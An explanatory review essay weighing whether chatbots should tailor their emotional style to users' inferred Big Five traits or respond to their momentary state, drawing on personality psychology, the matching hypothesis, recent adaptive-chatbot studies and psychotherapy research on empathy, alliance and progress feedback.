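# Should language models tailor their emotional style to inferred personality traits?

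## What tailoring emotional style to personality means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give the same advice in a warm, brisk, soothing or blunt style. Trait-tailoring means choosing that style based on an estimate of the user's personality. For example, a model might infer from one or more conversations that a user is unusually anxious or outgoing, and adjust its warmth, directness or reassurance to fit. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about a similar idea, that different people need different lessons or therapies, and much of the relevant evidence comes from schools and clinics.

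Suppose a user writes at 11 p.m. that they defend their thesis at nine the next morning, have read the slides six times without retaining anything, and feel sick. One reply might focus mostly on the feeling, telling the user that dread the night before is normal and that a bad evening won't undo finished work, then suggesting sleep. Another might acknowledge the feeling in half a sentence, then offer a plan to pick the four slides that matter most to the argument, say one sentence aloud for each, write down the two most likely questions, and stop at midnight. Neither reply is wrong or unkind, so what should decide between them?

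The model could base its decision on an inferred trait. If earlier conversations suggest that this user worries more than most people, the model reassures them on the assumption that worriers need reassurance. It could instead respond to the user's present state, the nausea and failing concentration described in the message, whatever their personality. It could also follow a stated preference. The user may have said last week, or might say now if asked, that they want a plan and no comforting. Or the model could have a fixed character, equally warm and frank with everyone. These approaches often lead to the same reply, but the replies differ when a usually calm person panics or a chronic worrier asks for bluntness.

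In this debate, emotional style means how a model handles feeling in conversation, including its warmth, reassurance, directness, expressiveness and readiness to challenge. It is separate from the information in the reply, though in practice the two overlap. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a student who writes to a professor twice, once in a panic and once full of ideas. In the paper's example, a skilled professor gives the student the same information both times but changes the framing and tone.

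### Traits, states and the distance between them

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, and a state is how a person feels or acts at a given moment. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) write in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* that states have the same content as the corresponding traits but apply over shorter periods. For example, someone low in neuroticism can be in a highly neurotic state for an evening.

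Psychologists usually describe personality using the Big Five traits. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* (2024) measured these with a 60-item questionnaire and describes them in a typical way. Extraverted people tend to be sociable, assertive and talkative, and agreeable people trusting, modest and warm. Conscientious people tend to be orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined, and open people imaginative, curious and fond of variety. People high in neuroticism are prone to anxiety, anger, low mood and self-consciousness. Neuroticism matters most in the thesis example because it concerns how easily a person becomes distressed.

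A person's behaviour at a given moment often differs a lot from their own average. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which participants rated their current behaviour several times a day, for instance on a handheld device over a few weeks. They rated each of five traits on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical person's ratings varied more from one occasion to the next than average ratings varied from person to person. They varied about as much as ratings of happiness and distress, which nobody thinks of as fixed. Yet each person's average over a whole week hardly changed from one week to another, and the weekly averages correlated at about .9. (A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities go together.) Fleeson concluded that traits predict trends in behaviour very well but predict single moments poorly.

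*Zooming into Real-Life Extraversion* (Breil, Geukes and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Fleeson and Gallagher pooled 15 studies in 2009, trait extraversion only weakly predicted how extraverted a person was on a single occasion (r = .18), but better predicted their average over many occasions (r = .42). Researchers also measure how much of the variation in states lies between people. Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier figures of 18 to 33%, but found 48 to 58% in their own sample of 1,596 people, so the size of the effect is less settled than summaries of this research tend to suggest.

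If ratings follow a bell curve and a quarter of the variation lies between people, a model that knew a user's average level exactly would still place them on the wrong side of the population average at one moment in three. If half of the variation lies between people, the error falls to one moment in four. With only a questionnaire score for extraversion (r = .18), the model would be wrong about 44 times in 100, which is close to chance.

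The evidence is weaker for written text. Harry, Ngong and their co-authors took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and had the language model GPT-4o answer personality, values and motivation questionnaires as though it were the post's author. About 73% of the variation in the answers was between posts by the same person. That figure includes measurement error, as Harry and Feng (2026) acknowledge in *Personas Are Not People*, and the error may be large. The team extracted features from each post by two separate methods, and the scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average. The team replies that the overall shape of the two profiles agreed much better, at r = .71, and that noise would not have given such similar results across 26 scales. Even so, some unknown part of the 73% probably does not reflect a change in the person.

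Traits can still be relevant to the choice of style. In the thesis example, the message already shows that the user is frightened, so the model needs no personality estimate to learn that. An estimate is useful only if it adds something the message lacks, such as how this person is likely to take reassurance or a plan. People differ in how they react to the same kind of situation. Bauditz and colleagues put 189 people through standardised online group discussions and tested 40 pairings of a personality state with a perceived feature of the situation. For 28 of them, the best-fitting statistical model let the strength of the link vary from person to person. Breil and colleagues found small but consistent effects of a similar sort in everyday conversations. People were more sociable in pleasant, undemanding situations, and this was especially true of extraverts. These findings do not establish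 that a language model can use a Big Five score to choose an emotional style that will help.

### The matching hypothesis

That further step is a case of the matching hypothesis, the claim that people do better when a treatment or style fits their characteristics. The psychologist Lee Cronbach gave the idea its modern form in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association.

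Cronbach complained that psychology had split in two. Experimenters looked for the treatment with the best average result and regarded differences between people as a nuisance, while testers measured those differences and took the treatment as given. Neither group was working out which treatment to give each person. A test can predict success accurately without helping to make that choice. In Cronbach's example, general intelligence tests are a poor guide to which curriculum a pupil should follow because they predict how well pupils will do in every subject. A school needs a measure of who will learn better from one curriculum than from the other.

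Cronbach cited a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna to show that such measures might exist. Some children watched a sound film about a boy and a toy elephant at the zoo, and others read the text of the soundtrack. Average comprehension barely differed between the groups, but scores on a general mental test correlated at .77 with learning from the film and at only .30 with learning from the text. If comprehension scores were about equally spread out in the two groups, able children learned more from the film and less able children learned more from the text. A school that compared only the averages would have missed this difference. Cronbach admitted that his whole argument assumed that interactions of this kind exist.

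Ten years later Gordon Paul applied the idea to psychotherapy. Paul wrote that researchers should ask "what treatment, by whom, is most effective for this individual", given the specific problem and the circumstances. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) connects later research on matching to this question and points out how quickly the possibilities multiply. A 1991 count found nearly one and a half million combinations of therapy, therapist, phase and type of patient. Paul's question is also broader than trait-tailoring. Problems and circumstances can change from one day to the next, so supporters of responsiveness, the continual adjustment of behaviour to what the other person says and does, can cite Paul as readily as supporters of matching by trait can. Alcohol researchers tested the narrower version on more than 1,700 patients in a trial named Project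 MATCH.

### When an interaction justifies matching

A trait-by-treatment interaction occurs when the difference between the effects of two treatments depends on a trait of the person treated. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, point out that demonstrating one requires at least four results, one for each of two treatments in each of two groups. Observing that anxious users do well with reassurance provides only one of the four.

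The figures in the table below are invented. Each is an average score out of 10 for how well users cope in the week after the conversation. Half of the users are high in neuroticism and half are low. The last two columns compare using the practical style for everybody with "matching", which here means reassurance for users high in neuroticism and the practical style for the others.

| Case | High neuroticism, reassuring | High neuroticism, practical | Low neuroticism, reassuring | Low neuroticism, practical | Practical for everybody | Matching |
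|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect only | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Interaction, same style best for all | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Crossover | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

If style has only a main effect, the practical style adds one point to every user's coping score. Users high in neuroticism score two points lower under either style, so neuroticism predicts coping but doesn't help in choosing a style. *Patient-Treatment Matching* (Mattson, 1994) calls such a characteristic an outcome predictor. Motivation is the standard example in alcohol treatment, because motivated patients do better in whichever programme they enter.

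The middle row contains a real interaction, since the practical style is better by one point for users high in neuroticism and by three points for the rest. But it is better for both groups, so even a model that knew every user's trait exactly should ignore the trait and use the practical style. Statisticians call this an ordinal interaction, and it can mislead. Matched pairs of user and style average 5.5 in this row, while mismatched pairs (practical for high neuroticism, reassuring for low) average 4.5. An experiment that compared only those two arrangements would report a success for matching, although using the practical style for everybody would have given 6. A study that Mattson describes has the same structure. Patients who regarded alcoholism as a bad habit did better with empathetic therapists than with confrontational ones, and patients who regarded it as a disease did equally well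 with both. A clinic that trusted this result would want empathetic therapists for everyone and would not need to ask patients about their beliefs. Where one treatment is expensive, an ordinal interaction can still show who can do without it, but a reassuring sentence is about as easy for a language model to produce as a practical one.

Only the crossover, or disordinal interaction, gives a reason to choose style by trait. In this case, matching yields an average of 6.5, compared with 6 if everybody gets the practical style and 5 if everybody gets the other. Cronbach had this situation in mind when he warned that the treatment with the highest average is rarely the best one to give to everybody. Mattson lists a possible example, also about manner, in which patients with a good self-image did better in highly confrontational group therapy and patients with a poor self-image did better in the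 standard programme. At the time of that review, other researchers had not replicated the matching findings it covered.

The same distinction applies to research on "learning styles", the belief that some pupils learn best from pictures and others from words or sound. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that instruction matched to a pupil's style beat unmatched instruction by 0.31 standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large). Matching helped learners of at least two styles, as a crossover requires, on only 26% of the outcome measures. In one experiment, students who pictured a set of statements remembered more of them than students who thought about their sound, whatever the students' supposed style. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged the benefits too small and too infrequent to justify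 matching.

Smith and Sechrest note that a study may find no crossover because the two lines cross outside the range it covers. A trial with mildly nervous students, for example, could miss a reversal among people with severe anxiety. They also warn that an interaction may appear on one outcome but not others. In the thesis example, a reassuring reply might leave anxious users feeling better that night, while a practical one might leave them better prepared in the morning. The choice of measure would then determine which style counted as the right match.

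A crossover also has to be large enough that tailoring still helps when the model sometimes misjudges the trait. In the last row of the table, a model that sorted users correctly three times in four would average 6, the same as giving everybody the practical style, and a less accurate model would do worse. A user low in neuroticism loses three points by getting reassurance instead of a plan, while a user high in neuroticism loses only one by getting the plan. With these figures, a model should switch to reassurance only when it is more than 75% sure that the user is high in neuroticism.

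## The case for tailoring to inferred traits

Supporters of trait-tailoring first argue that ordinary sympathy fails some users. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who each gave a bad presentation. One is a perfectionist who dwells on small flaws, and the other is resilient but frustrated at getting no useful feedback. A chatbot tells both not to be too hard on themselves. The resilient person may find this encouraging, but the perfectionist may feel that it belittles their sense of responsibility. An outside judge would probably give the reply a high score for empathy in both cases.

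Perfectionism tends to last, so a reply that fails a perfectionist today would probably fail them again next month. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) argues that people with different personalities and histories may need quite different support in similar situations. A model that had learned a user's traits could take them into account in every later conversation, even when the user wrote only a line.

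Supporters also doubt that users will supply the information themselves. Few people would complete a 60-item questionnaire before asking a chatbot for comfort, and someone in distress may struggle to explain what would help. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites earlier research in which users complained of generic replies and of chatbots that forgot them between sessions. Some worked hard to get ChatGPT to answer as they needed, using personas and repeated prompts. A model that inferred their needs would spare them this work. It can also change its manner after reading a paragraph of instructions, which no therapist can do.

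Much of this case depends on people differing stably in what comforts them, which neither team tested. Bauditz and colleagues found that people differ in how they react to the same kind of situation, but that doesn't establish that each person wants the same kind of comfort over time. A direct test would give the same people both styles on several occasions and check whether the same style consistently worked better for each of them.

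Some evidence suggests that generic empathy is not enough. For *EmoHarbor*, Ye and colleagues had language models play 100 users with detailed profiles, talk to 20 other models and rate their support out of 5. GPT-4o scored 3.70 for empathy but only 2.79 for how well its replies suited the user. The team concluded that current models consistently fail to tailor their support, but some of the stronger models did better in its tests. GPT-5 scored 3.66 for empathy and 3.80 for suitability, and DeepSeek-R1 also did better on suitability.

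Supporters have better evidence from a check with real people. Fifty participants rated 183 of their own conversations with chatbots, and a language model tried to predict the ratings. When the model read only the conversation, its scores for mood improvement correlated with the participants' at .43. Adding the participant's profile raised the correlation to .54, and adding a simulation of their thoughts and feelings at each turn raised it further to .61. Knowing about the person therefore provided useful information that the conversation lacked, as tailoring to traits requires. But the profiles also covered the person's problem, emotional state and goals, so personality may account for little of the improvement.

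### From a user's messages to a style

*Personality-Adaptive Conversational AI for Emotional Support* (2026) describes a complete trait-tailoring system built on GPT-4. After each message, the system runs five prompts on the conversation so far, one for each Big Five trait. Each prompt asks GPT-4 whether the user seems high or low on that trait and how confident it is. The trait stays at "neutral" until confidence exceeds 0.7, a threshold the designers chose as a cautious compromise. This threshold protects users only if GPT-4 is right about 70% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.7. In the invented crossover example above, the model needed to be more than 75% sure before reassurance was the better choice.

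The system then turns the estimates into style rules, which its designers took from the Zurich Model of Social Motivation. This psychological theory is built around three needs: safety (security), more or less excitement (arousal), and more or less closeness to other people (affiliation).

| Trait | Need | Rule if the user is high | Rule if the user is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Security | Give extra comfort and acknowledge worries | Affirm the user's stability and confidence |
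| Openness | Arousal | Suggest new ideas to explore | Keep to familiar topics |
| Extraversion | Arousal | Be lively and sociable | Be calm and leave room for reflection |
| Agreeableness | Affiliation | Be warm and collaborative | Be neutral and matter-of-fact |
| Conscientiousness | All three | Give organised, structured guidance | Be relaxed and flexible |

Before replying, the system adds the rules for every trait that isn't neutral to its standard instructions. If two rules conflict, security takes priority over arousal. If the system had classed the student with the thesis defence as high in neuroticism and conscientiousness and low in extraversion, it would comfort the student, keep its tone calm and offer a structured plan. This combines the two replies that seemed to compete. After the student's next message, the system would estimate all five traits again from the longer conversation.

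That table contains the whole matching hypothesis. The rule that worriers should get extra comfort assumes a trait-by-treatment interaction, and the designers adopted the rule because it seemed plausible and fitted the theory. If worriers cope better with a plan and little comfort, the system will use the wrong style with every worrier it correctly identifies.

Other designs differ mainly in what they track and how quickly they change. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026) divides warmth and dominance into five levels each, with a short written instruction for every level. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of conditions and follows rules for moving between them. After each message, the program calculates the probability of moving to each level. In the team's preferred settings for the assistant,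 the current level has a weight of 0.5, the earlier probabilities 0.3, the default level 0.1 and the new evidence about the user 0.1. The assistant's manner therefore changes only slightly after one angry message but a good deal after several in a row.

This design follows the user's momentary behaviour, but the more slowly its weights let old evidence fade, the more its estimate behaves like a trait. When 40 people tried the system, the model played an uncooperative patient seeking an appointment and became friendlier as they treated it warmly. The study tested realistic role-play for medical training and did not measure whether anyone felt supported. The model used in the study was also poor at scoring single messages, matching the experts' exact rating on at most 29% of test messages for warmth and 10% for dominance.

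In *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents*, Rahman and Desai (2026) propose giving assistants a "fluid personality." Before every reply, the model would adjust its role, such as coach, tutor or librarian, and how strongly it expresses its personality, based on the task, its urgency and the user's traits and history. An urgent medical reminder would be short and serious, and an introverted user would get a less talkative assistant. Rahman and Desai object to a fixed, friendly manner because it can make the assistant less credible on serious matters, though they add that strict formality can suppress rapport. They have not yet evaluated the framework, and much of their argument is about fitting style to the task, which a model could do without knowing the user's personality. Banna, Rahman and Tareq use a language model to fit a robot's speech to the user's Big Five traits.

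### Twenty simulated conversations

The test of the Zurich Model system involved no human users. GPT-4 simulated ten people, five at one extreme on all five traits and five at the other. Each simulated person had one conversation with the adaptive assistant and one with an ordinary supportive assistant. The 20 conversations had six exchanges each, for a total of 120 replies. A related model, GPT-4-turbo, was the main judge, and two members of the research team reviewed its scores.

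The system identified the overall profile correctly in 59 of 60 turns and applied its style rules in all 60. The judge found that the adaptive assistant met the user's "personality needs" in all 60 replies, and the ordinary assistant in only 5. *Personality-Adaptive Conversational AI for Emotional Support* reports a difference of 4.42 standard deviations, more than five times the usual threshold for a large effect. The two assistants scored the same for emotional tone and almost the same for relevance.

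The difference is that large mostly because of how the team set up the test. The simulated users had personalities as extreme as the scale allowed, and the judge could see each profile while deciding whether a reply suited it. Only one of the two assistants had instructions to suit the profile. The result shows that GPT-4 can follow the rules consistently and that another model can detect the difference. It doesn't show whether an anxious person would feel or cope better, because no anxious person took part.

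The team later had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same replies without seeing the profiles or knowing which assistant had written them. It still favoured the adaptive assistant, which makes it less likely that the original judge had simply rewarded replies for matching a profile it could see. In a harder test, the team simulated people with mixed traits and had both assistants answer identical messages. The system judged 58% of individual traits correctly, compared with 83% for the extreme profiles, mostly because it left more traits at neutral. Three judge models nevertheless preferred the adaptive replies.

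The judges may have this preference because partial tailoring is enough to make a reply fit the user better, or because they like replies written with more detailed guidance, whoever receives them. The team could test which explanation is right by giving some simulated users the rules meant for somebody else, and it lists such a test as future work. Without it, the study lacks the mismatched pairs that Smith and Sechrest's standard for an interaction requires.

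### Training a model to personalise

Developers can train a model to work out what each user needs, rather than write rules by hand. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025), Ye, Xiang and colleagues had a model write a reply, summarise the user's personality and emotional state from the conversation, and then rewrite the reply to suit. They trained the model to prefer the rewritten version, so that it would learn to produce such replies without the extra steps. Fifty undergraduates rated conversations with successive versions of the model, and four graduate students compared replies side by side. Both groups favoured the later versions. But the rewriting drew on the user's situation and feelings as well as personality, and the team didn't test how much each contributed.

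Zheng and colleagues took the approach further with a dataset, PersonaEmp. They began with 90,000 long-term interactions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and short "memories" that earlier researchers had extracted from them. They kept users whose memories included personal and emotional details. A language model then wrote a description of each user's personality and invented requests for support that the user might make. For one user, described as a shy reader with a few close friends and a dislike of sport, the model invented a request about friends who were planning an active weekend. The dataset has 2,780 users and 5,463 requests, with an average of fewer than four memories per user.

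Another model labelled each user low, medium or high on each Big Five trait. When two further models repeated the labelling, they gave the same label 84% and 82% of the time, and neither ever swapped high for low or low for high. Three human annotators checked 30 cases and judged 94% of the personality descriptions reasonable in light of the memories. These checks show that models reach similar, plausible conclusions from the same material, but not that the conclusions are true, since none of the users took a personality questionnaire. For example, every model might wrongly label someone disagreeable because they talk to ChatGPT mainly about work disputes.

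The labels also played a smaller part than the project's aim might suggest. The team used them to group users for testing, while training relied on the written descriptions, the memories and the situation.

In training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote several replies to each request. A larger model read the user's details, wrote criteria for that person and scored each reply on whether it understood the user's feelings, expressed that understanding in a way that suited them, and would seem supportive to them. The team rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and combined them with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. This meant a reply couldn't make up for an unsuitable manner by showing great insight. The program also deducted marks for incoherent or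 padded replies, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The table gives average scores out of 5 from two judge models. "New users" are people who were not in the training data, and a "new personality type" is a whole cluster of similar personalities that the team kept out of training.

| Model | Qwen judge, new users | Qwen judge, new personality type | DeepSeek judge, new users | DeepSeek judge, new personality type |
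|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.73 | 3.64 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| Generic empathy training | 4.24 | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| General training on user preferences | 4.41 | 4.19 | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Personalised empathy, one scoring round | 4.38 | 4.34 | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| Personalised empathy, eight scoring rounds | 4.53 | 4.44 | 3.58 | 3.38 |

Personalised training with eight scoring rounds scored highest in every column. The Qwen judge also supplied the scores used in training, so the DeepSeek figures are the fairer test. For new personality types, DeepSeek scored the best personalised model only 0.16 points higher than the model with generic empathy training. Generic training alone achieved about 70% of the improvement.

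A further experiment varied the memories about the user given to the trained model. The model averaged 4.34 with the right memories, 4.20 with none, and 3.47 with another user's. The drop with the wrong memories shows that the model was using them, and suggests that wrong information about a user could be worse than none. But the right memories added only 0.14 points, and even without any the model scored far above its starting score of 3.64. Most of the gain seems to have come from learning to write better supportive replies in general, although the requests themselves may have contained hints about the user.

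In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset that somebody dismissed their restaurant experience, and writes that the restaurant was where they learned to handle difficult people and stay calm under pressure. The untrained model replies that it is sorry. The personalised model replies that frustration is natural when the user knows how valuable those skills are, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to recognising a person with strong self-esteem. But a careful reader could have given the same reply from that message alone.

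The scores are also not very reliable. Three trained annotators rated how well 30 replies suited the user, and their ratings had an average rank correlation of only .12. The judge models agreed more closely with the human ratings, at .38 and .49. When trained annotators agree this little, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points is hard to interpret. The requests were invented, so there were no real users to rate the replies, though they would have been the best judges.

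The same experiments complicate the claim that tailoring is easy. Giving the untrained model a summary of the user's characteristics, or a few relevant memories, slightly lowered its scores. The best results required training with 24 scoring calls for every reply produced. A developer would need to do this training only once, though, and a larger model might make better use of a simple summary.

### What supporters can still say

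Supporters can fairly answer that most of these systems date from 2026, and that engineers normally check that a device works as designed before trying it on people. The Zurich Model team presents its simulation as such a check. The team estimates that a trial with about 35 people, each using both assistants, could detect a moderate benefit. That trial would show whether the adaptive assistant was better overall. To show that the match to personality was responsible, a trial would also have to give some participants a style chosen for a different personality, and would probably need many more people.

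Supporters of tailoring can add that a model need not act on a weak guess. If it is unsure of a trait, it can treat the trait as neutral and respond much as an ordinary assistant would. Designers can therefore limit the harm from errors by requiring more confidence before the model tailors its style, though it will then do so for fewer people.

The best reply from supporters of tailoring is that a model that adapts to nobody also imposes a style. Developers chose the typical chatbot's warm, encouraging manner, and it suits some temperaments better than others. In the PersonaEmp tests, generic empathy training helped users labelled low in openness noticeably less, at least according to the judge model. A user whom the default suits badly gets the wrong manner in every conversation. This is a good argument against assuming that one style fits everyone, but a weaker one for inferring personality,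 since a model could also learn that its manner was wrong from the user's reaction or by asking.

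## The case for responding to the moment instead

What a person needs can change within a single conversation. Suppose the student with the thesis defence first gets the practical reply, with its four slides and two likely questions. Ten minutes later they write that they have tried, but their hands are shaking and the words won't go in. More planning would be useless now, so a good helper would drop the slides, explain that fear often makes it hard to concentrate, and suggest ten minutes away from the screen. At half past eleven the student returns, calmer, and asks what to say if an examiner attacks the sample size. The student now wants help with an answer, and further comfort would get in the way. The right reply has changed twice in half an hour while the student's personality has stayed the same, so any single style chosen from a neuroticism score would have failed at some point.

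### Adjustment on every time scale

Psychotherapy researchers call this kind of adjustment responsiveness. *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* (Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko, 1998) defines it as "behavior that is affected by emerging context", which includes what each person comes to notice about the other. The paper contrasts it with "ballistic" action, which is fixed at the start and carries on whatever happens, and argues that no therapy is ballistic, since no two clients receive identical treatment.

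Responsiveness works on timescales from months to milliseconds. The table lists the four levels that Stiles and colleagues distinguish, and its last column adds rough equivalents for a chatbot.

| Level | In therapy | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of treatment | Assigning a client to a therapy that suits their problem | Deciding whether to coach, comfort or suggest seeing a person |
| Strategy | Forming a view of the case, and changing approach if it fails | Deciding what to work on over several conversations |
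| Tactics | Choosing topics, techniques and homework | Choosing a question, a plan or reassurance for the next reply |
| Moment to moment | Changing the wording of a sentence while saying it | Almost none in text |

The bottom row describes very fine adjustments. In one study of dinner-table talk, speakers stretched out a sound while a listener was still turning to look at them. In another, therapists delivering a painful interpretation seemed to pause partway through to support a client struggling with it. A chatbot that communicates by text normally learns nothing from the user until its reply is complete, so it can't adjust the reply midway to the user's reaction. Short replies reduce the problem because the user can react sooner.

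Stiles and colleagues count personality among the things a therapist can respond to, so tailoring to traits is itself a form of responsiveness, mostly at the upper levels of the table. The disagreement is about how much an estimate of someone's personality should determine what happens at the lower levels. The Zurich Model system, for instance, would keep comforting a user for as long as it classed them as a worrier, even if the last attempt at comfort made things worse.

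Responsiveness can also do harm. A hostile cross-examiner or a torturer watches the other person closely and adjusts to what they do. Stiles and colleagues therefore speak of "appropriate" responsiveness, which means doing what is needed to achieve a desired outcome, such as fewer symptoms, or to meet a standard, such as the principles of a school of therapy. A client may need something different from what they want at that moment. In one case they cite, a therapist sharply told an adolescent to get his dirty shoes off the couch, and a stalled treatment began to progress. The suggested explanation was that the boy's father had been too permissive, and the boy needed somebody to set a limit.

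Whether a response is appropriate also depends on its goal. Some schools of therapy approve of a therapist telling a withdrawn client something personal, while others consider it a mistake in technique. A chatbot's developer likewise has to decide what the replies are for before anyone can judge them. A model that skilfully adjusted its replies to keep people talking would be highly responsive without serving their interests.

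In a transcript that Labov and Fanshel analysed in 1977, a therapist changed course within a minute or so. Rhoda, a young student with anorexia, complained that her mother was staying away and had left her to run the house. The therapist suggested that the mother was overreacting to Rhoda's claims of independence, much as Rhoda had stopped eating when her family said she ate too much. Rhoda said nothing, then steered the conversation back to her mother. After some fumbling, the therapist softened the interpretation and changed approach, remarking that students living away from home usually have their meals and housekeeping done for them, and that nobody expects them to run a whole house while studying. Labov and Fanshel read the switch as an attempt to repair the relationship. The therapist learned from Rhoda's silence that this interpretation had failed at that moment, which no personality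 questionnaire could have shown. But we can't tell from the transcript whether the second approach helped her recover.

### Empathy and the working relationship

Supporters of responsiveness draw much of their evidence from studies of whether therapy clients who feel understood get better. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of .28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome. This corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes, a large share for a single feature of therapy. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers or therapists predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy, which test whether the therapist judged the client's experience correctly. Feeling understood may therefore involve more than being judged accurately.

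Empathy in this sense is different from producing sentences that sound empathetic. Therapists are trained to offer "empathic reflections", which restate the client's feelings or meaning. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples totalling 2,710 clients and found practically no relation between how much therapists did this and how well it worked (r = .02 at most). This held for the client's next remark, the session and the whole treatment. A chatbot that opens every reply by naming the user's feeling relies on the same technique.

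The reviewers conclude that timing, delivery and adjustment are critical, and they illustrate this with two moments from one client's therapy in which the same technique first failed and then succeeded. In an earlier session, the therapist guessed at the self-criticism behind the client Paula's feelings of failure. Paula was silent, sighed deeply, waited almost nine seconds and said no. Near the end of treatment, she described becoming more assertive and worried about going too far. The therapist summed this up as finding a healthy balance, and Paula agreed before the sentence was over, nodding in time with the therapist.

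This explanation is plausible, but the pooled studies didn't test it, because none measured how skilfully therapists delivered their reflections. Another possibility is that therapists reflect more when a client is struggling, which would hide a real benefit. Kramer and Stiles give a parallel example in which therapists repeat interpretations more often to clients with little insight. Those clients also tend to do worse, so interpretations could appear harmful even if they helped.

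Researchers have studied the working relationship, or "alliance", even more than empathy. The alliance usually covers the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals of therapy and how to pursue them. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 samples, around 30,000 patients in total, and found that a stronger alliance was associated with better outcomes (r = .278).

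Both results are correlational. Patients who are already improving may think better of their therapist, and patients with milder problems may find it easier to cooperate and to recover. In many studies, the patient rates the relationship and the outcome, so a tendency to answer cheerfully or gloomily could produce a correlation between them. Researchers can't ethically test for cause by assigning people to a bad relationship.

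Flückiger and colleagues could check part of this using 66 studies in which researchers had also adjusted for other factors, such as how ill patients were at the start or how much they had improved early on. The average correlation fell only from .25 to .22 after adjustment, so the measured factors explain little of the correlation. It varied somewhat more with timing, from .22 when patients rated the alliance in the first five sessions to .30 near the end, as one would expect if improvement also raises the ratings.

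A better design compares each patient with themselves. Aafjes-van Doorn, Bar-Sella and colleagues (2022), in *Within-patient perceptions of alliance and attunement*, followed 173 patients of 23 trainee therapists with monthly questionnaires. When a patient rated the alliance higher than they usually did, they tended to be functioning better a month later, even after the team adjusted for the patient's earlier functioning. A stable trait can't produce this pattern by itself, because it is the same every month. But another change in the patient's life could, such as a new job that improves both their mood and their view of therapy.

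Patients in the same study also rated how attuned and responsive their therapist had been, a measure closer to the theory than the alliance is. Changes in that score did not significantly predict later functioning, which fits poorly with the responsive view. An earlier analysis of 38 of these patients had linked the score to functioning, but both were measured at the same session, so either could have influenced the other.

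Few studies have measured responsiveness directly. *The assessment of therapist responsiveness in psychotherapy research* (Esposito, Cuomo and colleagues, 2024) found only 11, which used three different definitions and a variety of instruments. Five of them examined outcomes, and all five reported a positive link. One of those five was the study of 38 patients, so the larger follow-up already weakens this evidence.

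Kramer and Stiles offer a reason why ratings of empathy and alliance predict outcomes better than counts of techniques do. A count records only what the therapist did, while a rating also includes a judgement about whether it was the right thing to do. This would explain the gap between .28 and .02, but it makes the higher figure less useful to someone designing a chatbot. We would expect clients to do better when therapists do the right thing, and the correlation doesn't show how to work out what that is. A therapist who chose a manner well from a client's personality would also earn high ratings for empathy. The correlations therefore support good judgement about what a person needs, but they don't show whether it should be based on the latest message or on a longer acquaintance.

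### Giving therapists their patients' scores

Randomised trials of progress feedback come closer to testing adjustment itself. Patients fill in a short symptom questionnaire, usually at every session, and the therapist sees the scores. Some systems compare the scores with the recovery expected of similar patients and flag patients who are "not on track". The therapist then decides whether to change anything. The comparison group receives the same kind of therapy without the feedback.

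Therapists need help tracking how their clients are doing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which therapists were poor at predicting which patients would get worse and sometimes failed to notice when symptoms had clearly escalated. Therapists and clients also often disagree about how empathetic the therapist is. If trained people who can see and hear a client miss these things, a model working from typed messages probably will too.

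de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations more than therapy without it, or 0.18 if only the randomised trials count. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 means that the average patient with feedback ended up better off than about 56% of those without. The drop-out rate was 20.9% with feedback and 24.5% without.

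Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. In many of the trials, the questionnaire that supplied the feedback also measured the result, and patients who discuss their answers every week may learn to answer differently. Studies that used a separate measure found an effect of only 0.08. An earlier review of 12 randomised trials of the two best-known systems found no significant difference in outcomes. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* lists eleven such meta-analyses, with effects ranging from negligible to medium.

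Therapists may need help deciding how to respond, as well as a warning that a patient is getting worse. Among patients who were not on track, de Jong and colleagues found an effect of 0.04 in studies that gave therapists only raw scores, and 0.36 in studies that added tools for working out what was wrong, such as low motivation or a poor relationship, and what to do about it. The two figures come from different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain the gap. But the results suggest that a chatbot that correctly detects that a user is getting worse will do little good unless it can also give a better reply.

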